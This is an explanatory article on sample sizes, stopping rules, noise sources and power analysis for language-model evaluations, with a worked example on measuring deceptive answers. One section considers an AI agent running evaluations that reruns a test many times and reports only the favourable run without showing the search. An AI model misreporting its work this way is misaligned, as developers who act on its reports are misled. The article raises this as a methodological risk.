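# Pre-specified sample sizes and stopping rules for experiments on language-model outputs

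## What does it mean to fix an evaluation's size and stopping rule in advance?

An evaluation measures a language model's behaviour or ability by scoring its outputs on a set of questions or tasks. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the score is an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result. Fixing an evaluation's size and stopping rule in advance means writing down, before collecting any outputs, how many to sample and what will end the sampling.

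The practice is older than language models. Clinical researchers have long had to register their trials, and psychologists began doing so after a run of failed replications. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes the best-known case, a 2015 project that repeated published studies and got statistically significant results in 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. Critics put much of the blame on choices that researchers made after seeing results, including when to stop collecting data. Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluations of language models are experiments too, and that the people who run them have mostly ignored other sciences' work on planning experiments.

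### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, which the user can usually set. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example with four candidate tokens scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a 64% chance of being drawn at temperature 1, 87% at temperature 0.5 and 45% at temperature 2. Temperature 0 conventionally means always taking the top token.

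The randomness comes from an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number, the seed. With the same seed, model, prompt and numerical conditions, the model produces the same answer. But numerical conditions rarely stay the same outside a carefully controlled machine. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to server load. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A busy server processes more requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. Even at temperature 0, the resulting tiny difference in rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

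One different token can change the result when the model is acting as an agent, taking many steps with tools. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of twelve agent set-ups ten times on the same 500 software-repair tasks. The best and worst runs of each set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and runs still varied at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning matched for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. This led to different first commands, and only one run fixed the bug.

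Short answers seem to vary less between runs than long chains of actions. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured whether a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests. A single answer agreed with the verdict from five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Length is a likely reason, since a long chain of actions has more places to diverge.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless low temperature is itself under study, because it changes the behaviour that the evaluation measures. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question deceptively in three draws out of ten (a draw is one output sampled from the model for one question), and a single token determines the answer. At temperature 0, the model would always choose the more likely token, which would remove the noise but also make the model count as honest on that question.

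### One example, and the vocabulary it needs

Suppose a model gives deceptive answers to 20% of a certain kind of question, such as those where the truth would expose the model's own mistake. Its developer changes the training, hoping to cut the share to 15%. Both percentages are true rates, meaning averages over every question of that kind and every answer the model might give. Nobody observes these rates, but an experimenter can estimate them by putting 400 questions to the old model and 400 to the new one, sampling one answer to each, and having a grader mark every answer as deceptive or not.

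The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share p and n questions. With p = 0.20 and n = 400, it is 2 percentage points, so the old model would score between about 16% and 24% in 95% of runs (complete passes of the evaluation). The new model, at a true 15%, would mostly score between 11.5% and 18.5%. These ranges overlap, and the better model would look worse in about one experiment in thirty.

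The *effect size* is the difference between the two rates, here 5 percentage points. The *null hypothesis* is the claim under test, usually that there is no effect, which here means that the training change did not alter the rate of deception. A statistical test measures how badly the data fit that claim.

Suppose the scores match the true rates exactly, with 80 deceptive answers from the old model and 60 from the new. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation hold. If the two scores are treated as independent, the p-value is about 0.06. Experimenters compare it with a threshold, alpha, most often 0.05, which is also the *false-positive rate*, the probability of reporting an effect when there is none. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests,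 P values, confidence intervals, and power* that alpha is set in the design and must not be changed in light of the data, whereas the p-value is calculated from the data.

The result is therefore not significant at the usual threshold, although the effect is real and the experiment measured it at its full size. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when that effect exists. With 400 questions per model and a true drop of 5 points, power is about 46%. A p-value above the threshold in this design is very weak evidence about whether the training worked.

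A *confidence interval* is more informative. The 95% interval here runs from a rise of 0.3 points in the rate of deception to a fall of 10.3 points. Effects in this range fit the data reasonably well, and they include both no effect and cutting deception in half. Over many valid experiments, 95% of the intervals built this way contain the true effect, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. Similarly, p = 0.06 does not mean there is a 6% chance that the training change did nothing. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

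The example is also limited because it compares two particular models, and training is random. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model, changing only the seed, which set some initial weights and the order of the data, and found that its scores moved roughly twice as much as the sampling error from a 1,000-question benchmark. An experimenter needs more than one trained copy to show that a training method reduces deception, and not just that one model deceives less than another.

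### What the plan settles

Greenland and colleagues list, among the assumptions behind a p-value, that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. A p-value also assumes that nobody used them to decide how much data to collect. If an experimenter gets a p-value of 0.04 from 400 questions but would have added another hundred after seeing 0.08, that 0.04 doesn't mean the same thing as it would if they had planned to stop at 400 regardless.

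The *stopping rule*, which says when sampling ends, is part of the experiment even when it has no visible effect. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* defines it formally as a sequence of functions, one for each stage, each of which takes the data so far and returns "stop" or "continue". The simplest rule is "Ask 400 questions, then stop". "Test after 200, stop if the difference is very large, otherwise go on to 400" is also a good rule, provided that the analysis allows for the extra test.

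For the deception experiment, the plan has to settle at least these:

- The number of questions, and the pool they come from.
- The draws per question. Asking 400 questions once and asking 100 questions four times both cost 400 outputs, but they do not buy the same precision, because extra draws do nothing about the luck of which questions came up.
- The smallest effect of interest: the smallest difference that would change a decision or a conclusion. If the developer would not bother to ship a change that cut deception by less than 5 points, it is 5 points.
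- The looks, meaning how many times the experimenter will test the partial data, and when. None is a fine answer.
- The maximum sample, at which sampling ends whatever the results.

The experimenter also records alpha, the target power and the test in the same document. Writing them together can expose a bad design before the experiment runs. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. With 400 questions per model, it is about 7 points, so an experimenter who wants to detect a 5-point difference should see that the evaluation is too small.

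An experimenter can still explore before fixing the size and stopping rule. Exploratory work generates hypotheses, and confirmatory work tests a hypothesis stated beforehand. The developer might try a dozen phrasings of the questions, read transcripts, and notice that the drop in deception is largest when the model has broken a user's file. That discovery is useful, but testing it requires fresh data, because the data that suggested the idea would be a poor test of it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators called NAAIMES, recommends tuning prompts and settings on one set of questions and reporting results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation.

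Those percentages can leave the final test with too little statistical power, since on a 500-question benchmark it would have only 100 to 150 questions. NAAIMES calls them a rule of thumb and also recommends using power analysis to choose the number of questions, which seems the better guide where the two conflict. The document mostly concerns tests of ability and does not cover tests of how a model tends to behave, such as this one, but its reasoning about fresh data applies equally to them. It also counts preregistration, recording the plan with a timestamp before the data come in, as best practice.

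### Three ways to depart from the plan

*Optional stopping* means using the results so far to decide whether to keep sampling, then analysing the data as if the sample size had been fixed in advance. For example, an experimenter gets p = 0.06 after 400 questions per model, adds 50 more, tests again, and continues until p falls below 0.05.

*Selective rerunning* means repeating a whole run and reporting only the favourable one. For example, the experimenter asks both models the 400 questions five times, sees a convincing drop in deception on the fourth run, and reports only that run.

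*Specification search* is changing prompts, settings, data or analysis until the desired result appears. For example, an experimenter might reword the system prompt, narrow the grader's definition of "deceptive", drop a category of question, and stop when the training change looks effective.

Optional stopping, selective rerunning and specification search are easy to confuse because each starts with a disappointing result and ends with a pleasing one. They differ in what the experimenter does after collecting the first 400 answers per model. In optional stopping, the experimenter adds new answers to them. In selective rerunning, the experimenter replaces them with new answers and changes nothing else. In specification search, the experimenter changes the experiment or its analysis. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) draws similar distinctions in its catalogue of twelve ways to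 turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. Optional stopping stands out in that list because it enlarges the dataset and leaves the analysis unchanged. The paper treats the choice of which whole studies to report as a separate problem.

Optional stopping and selective rerunning need different remedies. Optional stopping keeps all the data, so a test that allows for repeated looks can handle it. No such test can make up for the four missing runs in selective rerunning. The remedy there is to report every run, which makes repetition useful. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centred model, reports the mean and spread of three runs with different seeds for each benchmark.

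Specification search is harder to correct, because each version of the experiment measures something slightly different and may have a different true effect. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to drift towards a number seen earlier, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have picked three models that agreed and called the result robust.

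### When an AI agent runs the experiment

Human researchers, honest or not, are limited by the cost of participants and by boredom. Stefan and Schönbrodt assume in their simulations that researchers do not automate the search with a script, which is a fair assumption about psychologists. But an AI agent that runs evaluations already works by writing scripts, and it can repeat the deception test with new seeds by adding a loop a few lines long. Vaccaro says that trying one more configuration takes seconds and costs pennies. How often agents do this is a separate, empirical question.

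The write-up may also show no sign of the search. An agent that ran the comparison once and an agent that ran it twenty times and kept the best result can both report 400 questions per model, one draw per question, and a drop in deception from 20% to 13%. The discarded runs may still be in a log, but they will be noticed only if someone kept the log and reads it.

Vaccaro quotes an opposing argument from Horton and other economists, who wrote in 2023 that when an experiment takes a dollar and thirty seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. The argument has some merit, because a sceptical reader can rerun the deception test as cheaply as the agent did, and fresh questions would usually expose a lucky result. Vaccaro replies that low cost also makes it easy to search through versions of an experiment, and that rerunning the published version reveals nothing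 about the earlier ones. Her reply seems right for safety experiments in particular, because a developer may act on the agent's report before anyone has repeated the test.

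## How noisy is an evaluation score, and what counts as one observation?

The standard error of 2 percentage points in the deception example applies to 400 separate questions, each answered once. Other ways of collecting 400 answers give less precise estimates, sometimes much less. How much precision is lost depends on where the randomness comes from and what the experimenter wants to draw a conclusion about.

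### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

Miller splits the score on question i into two parts:

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the model's expected score on that question, which for a yes-or-no grade is the probability of a deceptive answer. The other part, ε_i, is the luck of the particular draw. This luck averages zero on every question, so the variances of the two parts add (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). Averaging K independent draws per question divides the variance of the luck by K but does nothing to x_i. Averaging over n independently chosen questions then divides both variances by n:

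Var(mean score) = Var(x)/n + E[σ_i²]/(nK)

The between-question variance, Var(x), measures how much the questions differ in how often they elicit deception. The random variation in the score on question i has variance σ_i², which equals x_i(1 − x_i) for yes-or-no grades. The within-question variance, E[σ_i²], is the average of σ_i² over questions. The standard error is the square root of the whole sum.

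Suppose a model deceives 20% of the time overall on each of two pools of questions. In the first pool, it deceives 40% of the time on half the questions and never on the rest, so the between-question variance is 0.04 and the within-question variance is 0.12. In the second pool, it deceives 80% of the time on a quarter of the questions and never on the rest, so the between-question variance is 0.12 and the within-question variance is 0.04.

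| Questions × draws | Total answers | Standard error, mild pool | Standard error, sharp pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 400 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 × 4 | 400 | 2.6 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 × 40 | 4,000 | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 × 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |

In the mild pool, 100,000 answers to 100 questions give a score no more precise than 400 answers to 400 questions, and in the sharp pool the score is much less precise. K does not appear in Var(x)/n, so only new questions can shrink that term. The simple formula √(p(1 − p)/n) with n = 100,000 would give a standard error of 0.13 points, which is 16 times too small for the mild pool and 27 times too small for the sharp one.

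Miller advises adding draws until E[σ_i²]/K is small compared with Var(x). If the x_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, taking two draws per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and taking four cuts it by half. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, however many draws are taken. When the answer is a single token, the experimenter can skip the draws and read the token's probability from the model, which removes the within-question variance.

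Lowering the temperature may only move variance from the sampled answers to the questions, without reducing the total. If a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions, Var(x), is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and Var(x) triples to 1/4. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the sampled answers at temperature 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

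### Which questions is the score about?

The between-question term matters only if the questions represent a larger set. Suppose a developer has a list of 100 questions that an old model answered deceptively, and wants to know whether a patch fixed them. Those questions are the whole target, so the between-question term drops out, and enough draws can make the estimate as precise as the developer wants. With four draws for each question in the mild pool, the standard error would be 1.7 points instead of 2.6. Wang's examples of fixed targets are a driving-theory exam with published questions and a set of particular open problems in mathematics.

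More often the developer wants to know how the model will answer questions that haven't been written yet, and then both terms matter. Wang imagines two deterministic models, one getting 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other 52. Rerunning either model on the same questions would give the same score, but each score still has a standard deviation of about 5 points because the questions are a random sample.

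Repeating an evaluation on the same questions and reporting the spread therefore measures only within-question variance. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for building its confidence intervals this way. The criticism seems right if readers take the score as a measure of general skill, as most do. The leaderboard for a later version requires at least five trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026), but extra trials don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

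For anyone who wants the run-to-run noise, calculating it question by question gives a more precise estimate than using the spread of a few overall scores. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate.

When two models answer the same questions, the between-question variance that affects the comparison is the variance of the *difference* between their expected scores, which is small if both tend to deceive on the same questions. Suppose new training cuts the rate of deception on each susceptible question in the mild pool from 40% to 30%. With 100 questions and 40 draws each, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points if each model gets its own sample of questions, and 0.9 if they share one. Extra draws per question are worthwhile here, unlike in the table above,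 because sharing the questions has already removed most of the variance from question sampling.

Real benchmarks seem to follow this pattern. Across many pairs of models, Wang found that the noise from draws usually exceeded the noise from questions when both models answered the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest statistically significant difference between two typical models fell from 11 points to between 2 and 4 when Wang compared them on the same questions and averaged over draws. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, though, and the balance between the two sources of noise could be different in a test of deception.

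### How much do identical agent runs differ?

Agents have sources of randomness beyond token sampling, such as tool execution and timing, which Bjarnason and colleagues point to. The provider of a hosted model can also change its software or routing at any time. Randomness that affects each task separately averages out. But a software update halfway through an experiment shifts the results of all later tasks together, and more runs after the update only measure the new version more precisely. Alternating runs between the two models protects a comparison from this shift.

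On a benchmark of 500 tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. Results on single tasks are far less stable. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, but over five runs it would solve 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, included an accidental control. Two of its set-ups differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so their first attempts should have matched. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one set-up and failed in the other. Two draws on a question disagree with probability 2x_i(1 − x_i), so the share of tasks that flip is twice the within-question variance, here about 0.06. A single repeat run is therefore enough to estimate this variance roughly. On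 500 tasks, it would imply a run-to-run standard deviation of about 1.1 points, which is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

A steady overall score can hide inconsistent results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 scenarios, and its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet the agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and was inconsistent on the other 16. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent attempted 107 planning and optimisation tasks three times each. It solved 47 at least once and 14 every time.

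When an evaluation has only one task, run-to-run noise can't average out across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. They scored each program by AUC, the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The median pairing's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across runs, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. With three runs per pairing, comparisons put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Because all 312 runs used the same task, they don't show which pairing would do best on another. The programs also kept only a third of their improvement when the researchers scored them on flights from a later year.

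### Noise from the grader

If a model-based grader sometimes marks the same answer differently, repeated grading averages out the inconsistency but not the grader's consistent errors. Suppose a grader misses 10% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. True deception rates of 20% and 15% would then appear on average as 22% and 17.75%, so a 5-point drop would appear as 4.25 points at any sample size.

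In *AgentLens*, which kept its grader fixed, whether the agent finished the job accounted for 60.5% of the variation between runs, more than judge scores did. The grader may matter more when it changes. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers score the same texts on several qualities. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts, though the share was 74% for sentiment. The rest came from which model did the scoring and how it reacted to particular texts.

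*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates noise that averaging can reduce within one design from the effects of choices that stay fixed, such as the scoring method. The first kind includes noise from the choice of questions or the wording of prompts. For the second, the paper recommends reporting how the result changes under other choices. In the deception test, this could mean grading the same saved answers with two or three models, which costs far less than collecting new answers.

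### Related questions

The variance formula assumes that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or put the same problem in several languages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several answers wrong together. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which add a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

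Here c labels the group, i and j are two questions in it, and s̄ is the mean score. When scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products tend to be positive and the standard error grows. If the answers in each group always agree, each group counts as one observation. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the simple one, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the ratio was 1.10.

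A planner can use the *design effect* from survey sampling to predict how much grouping questions increases the variance of a score. Grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested such predictions on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of school maths problems from templates. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. In the ten-template case, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Since ρ was about 0.74, the design effect was 7.7, and the 100 problems gave about as much precision as 13 independent ones.

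Relatedness varies a lot between benchmarks. Qiu found a typical ρ below 0.04 for software-repair tasks grouped by code repository. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Clustered methods also need a fair number of groups. Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to clustered standard errors, gave 85% coverage with ten templates. Resampling whole repositories gave 53% with two repositories and 0% with one, because a single group contains no information about how groups differ. Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the interval accordingly, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores. A deception test that rewords 20 scenarios into 400 questions would need the same care, and an AI agent asked to write 400 questions could easily produce such a test.

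### One trained model is one observation of a training method

*Pseudo-replication* means counting dependent observations as if they were independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that records a million data packets in one run, which is one experimental unit observed a million times. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment. In a test of a fine-tuning method, the model receives the treatment, so a thousand outputs sampled from one fine-tuned model count as one observation of the method.

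Biologists often make this mistake. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, examined a random sample of studies that treated parent animals and measured their offspring, much as a developer changes a model and measures its answers. They found pseudo-replication in 46% of the studies and correct replication in 22%. The rest gave too little information to judge.

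Randomness in training adds another term to the variance, τ²/m, where τ is the standard deviation of the true rate across training runs and m is now the number of trained copies. Adding questions or draws does not reduce this term because, as Wang notes, a training seed can shift the answers to all questions together.

This term can be large in safety tests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and measured how often the resulting models complied with 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, compliance was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, although sampling error alone would have a standard deviation of about 2 points. Fine-tuning raised compliance in every combination by enough to be clear despite the seed noise. But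 a researcher using a single seed could have got the wrong answer to a finer question, such as whether the Llama models complied more at a higher temperature. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, changing only the seed moved accuracy by up to 7.7 points, more than any change to data or method did.

Suppose a new training method has no effect, and the true rate of deception varies between trained copies with a standard deviation of 3 points around 20%. A developer trains one copy with each method and asks each copy 1,000 questions. If the developer treats every answer as an independent observation of the method, any difference above 3.5 points will count as significant. But the difference has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, mostly from random variation in training, so the developer will find a significant effect about 45% of the time instead of 5%. With 10,000 questions per copy,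 the false-positive rate rises to about 80%, because the larger sample measures the accidental difference between the two copies more precisely.

The remedy is to train several copies with each method and reduce each copy's results to one number. Suppose five copies trained the old way deceive on 17%, 19%, 20%, 22% and 23% of 1,000 questions, and five trained the new way deceive on 13%, 14%, 16%, 17% and 20%. The averages are 20.2% and 16%. Applied to these ten numbers, a t-test, the standard test for small sets of measurements, gives a p-value of about 0.03 and a 95% interval for the drop of 0.5 to 7.9 points. Pooling all 10,000 answers would give a p-value of about one in 20 million and an interval of 2.7 to 5.7 points, which would greatly overstate how certain we are about the method's effect.

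Pre-specifying the analysis does not prevent mistakes about what counts as one observation. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) pre-specified a comparison of two penalty settings with 90 pairs of results, but some of the pairs were two readings of the same trained model. By the paper's own account, this overstated the sample size roughly tenfold. The difference was significant with 90 pairs but not with the right unit.

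What counts as one observation depends on the claim. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, a reply to Lazic and colleagues, makes this point about repeated measurements on one mouse, which can mislead a researcher who wants to learn about mice in general. A developer deciding which of two finished models to release can treat answers to 1,000 unrelated questions as 1,000 observations, because the decision concerns only those two models. A paper recommending the training method can't, because its claim also covers other models trained that way.

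### Intervals for small evaluations

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on small evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 evaluations for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and smaller evaluations did worse. Bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the observed data, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

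The failure is plainest near 0% and 100%, where many safety results lie. If a model gives no deceptive answers to 20 questions, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For a single score on independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed share and z is 1.96 for 95%. With no deceptive answers out of 20, it runs from 0% to 16%. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every true rate is equally likely, updates on the data, and gives nearly the same result, 0.1% to 16%. The "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than it needs to be.

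For comparing two models on a small set of questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, ideally ones that account for the shared questions. With grouped questions, even intervals from Miller's clustered standard errors contained the true value too rarely in their small simulations, and only a Bayesian model of the groups reached the target coverage. The main simulations favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because they generate the data from the same assumptions those methods use. When the assumptions differed, the intervals for a single score became too wide on small samples, which is usually the safer error.

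Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the usual interval is safe. For 400 independent questions and a rate near 20%, the choice of interval hardly matters, because the usual one runs from 16.1% to 23.9% and Wilson's from 16.4% to 24.2%. The choice matters much more for a test of 30 expensive agent tasks, or for any behaviour that the model shows only once or twice.

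## How large must an evaluation be to detect an effect that matters?

An experimenter can use power analysis to calculate how many questions an evaluation needs, given the smallest effect of interest, alpha, the target power and the expected noise. If a benchmark has a fixed number of questions, the experimenter can instead calculate the minimum detectable effect and decide whether the evaluation is worth running.

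### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends sizing an evaluation to detect the smallest change that would alter an engineering decision, "not the difference you hope to report". In the deception example, that change is a 5-point drop, even if the developer expects a drop of 10. An evaluation sized for a 10-point drop would detect a 5-point drop only about a quarter of the time.

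Many research questions aren't tied to a single decision, so the choice of a smallest effect of interest is partly arbitrary. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether ChatGPT becomes less persuasive when people first read that it is biased against their political party. They set their smallest effect of interest at 0.15 standard deviations, which they translated into a 25% loss of persuasiveness, and they write that they have "no scientific justification for this number". They chose it because ChatGPT would still be very persuasive after a 25% loss. That seems to favour a larger threshold, since a loss that leaves ChatGPT very persuasive might not matter much.

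The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 40%. The study therefore shows that such warnings reduce persuasion, but not that they reduce it by at least 25%. A significant result only rules out a zero effect, so the experimenter still has to compare the interval with the smallest effect of interest.

A pilot is a bad source for the effect size. With 50 questions per model, the difference between the two deception rates has a standard error of 7.6 points, so a true 5-point drop could easily look like 12. A developer who planned for 12 points would use 128 questions per model, which gives only 18% power to detect the 5-point drop. The pilot could also show no drop by chance, leading the developer to abandon a useful change.

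Pilots are better for estimating the baseline rate and the noise. Even these estimates are rough, so Jarmak advises adding a margin to the sample size and cites a recommendation from reinforcement learning to use at least 20 pilot runs. The persuasion study also used a pilot to convert 0.15 standard deviations into a percentage. In that pilot, conversations with ChatGPT moved people's views by 0.91 points on a five-point scale. In the main study they moved views by 1.20 points when there was no warning, so 0.15 standard deviations was actually a loss of about 18%.

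### The formula for two rates

Suppose two models have true rates p₁ and p₂, and each answers its own n questions once. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

A two-sided test with an alpha of 5% reports a difference when the observed one is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Over many repeats of the experiment, the observed differences form a bell curve around the true difference, δ. If δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of the experiments would give a significant result. To raise this to 80%, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives

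n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Detecting a drop from 20% to 15% requires 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.05², or 903 questions per model. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, which raises the number to 1,209.

Because the formula divides by δ², halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of questions:

| True drop from 20% | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 197 |
| 5 points | 903 |
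| 2.5 points | 3,823 |
| 1.25 points | 15,690 |

Detecting a change in rare behaviour requires a large sample, even when the relative change is large. A fall from 20% to 10% takes 197 questions per model to detect, but a fall from 2% to 1% takes 2,316, and one from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 23,500. When both rates shrink tenfold, the variance shrinks about tenfold but δ² shrinks a hundredfold, so the required sample grows about tenfold.

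*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of flattering answers, calculates that detecting a difference between 50% and 57% requires 796 observations per condition. The formula above gives 794 because, unlike the study's software, it does not pool the two rates when calculating the threshold for significance. The paper treats 796 as an approximate benchmark, since the calculation assumes independent observations and the final analysis involved repeated measurements.

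Related questions multiply the required sample size by the design effect. If a deception test has ten rewordings of each scenario and 30% of the variance lies between scenarios, the design effect is 3.7, so a test that would need 903 independent questions needs about 3,340. For a claim about a training method, the formula gives the number of separately trained copies of the model. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between copies and each copy answers 1,000 questions, detecting a 5-point drop takes about eight copies per method.

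### Asking both models the same questions

Miller gives a formula for two models that answer the same questions, with K_A and K_B draws per question:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The first bracket is the same 2.8 as before, for an alpha of 5% and 80% power. The within-question variances of the two models are σ_A² and σ_B². The remaining term, ω², is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' expected scores, and it is small when training changes every question's rate by a similar amount. Rearranging the formula gives the minimum detectable effect for a fixed set of questions:

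δ = (z_{α/2} + z_β) × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n]

In Miller's example, 198 questions have ω² = 1/9 and within-question variances of 1/6. The minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points with one draw per question and 7.5 with ten, and unlimited draws would lower it only to 6.6. If the developer could get 1,980 questions and ask each one once, the minimum detectable effect would be 4.2 points, with the same number of answers as ten draws on 198 questions. Miller derives 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models' expected scores, but that correlation gives 1/12. With 1/12, the effects for one and ten draws on 198 questions would be 12.9 and 6.8 points.

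The best design for the deception example depends on how deception is spread over the questions. In the mild pool from the previous section, half the questions elicit deception, and the new training cuts the deception rate on those questions from 40% to 30%. In the sharp pool, a quarter do, and we suppose the training cuts the rate on them from 80% to 60%. The overall rate drops from 20% to 15% in both pools.

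| Design | Questions needed, mild pool | Questions needed, sharp pool |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, 1 draw | 903 per model | 903 per model |
| Shared questions, 1 draw | 715 | 338 |
| Shared questions, 4 draws | 185 | 103 |
| Shared questions, 10 draws | 79 | 55 |

Giving both models the same questions helps most in the sharp pool, where they tend to deceive on the same ones. Drawing more answers per question further reduces the number of questions needed but increases the total number of answers. In the mild pool, the total per model rises from 715 answers with one draw per question to 740 with four and 790 with ten. Extra draws are worthwhile mainly when questions are scarce or expensive to write.

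The best split of a budget follows from the same formula. If a new question costs r times as much as one answer from each model, the number of draws that gives the most precision for the money is

K = √(r × (σ_A² + σ_B²) / ω²)

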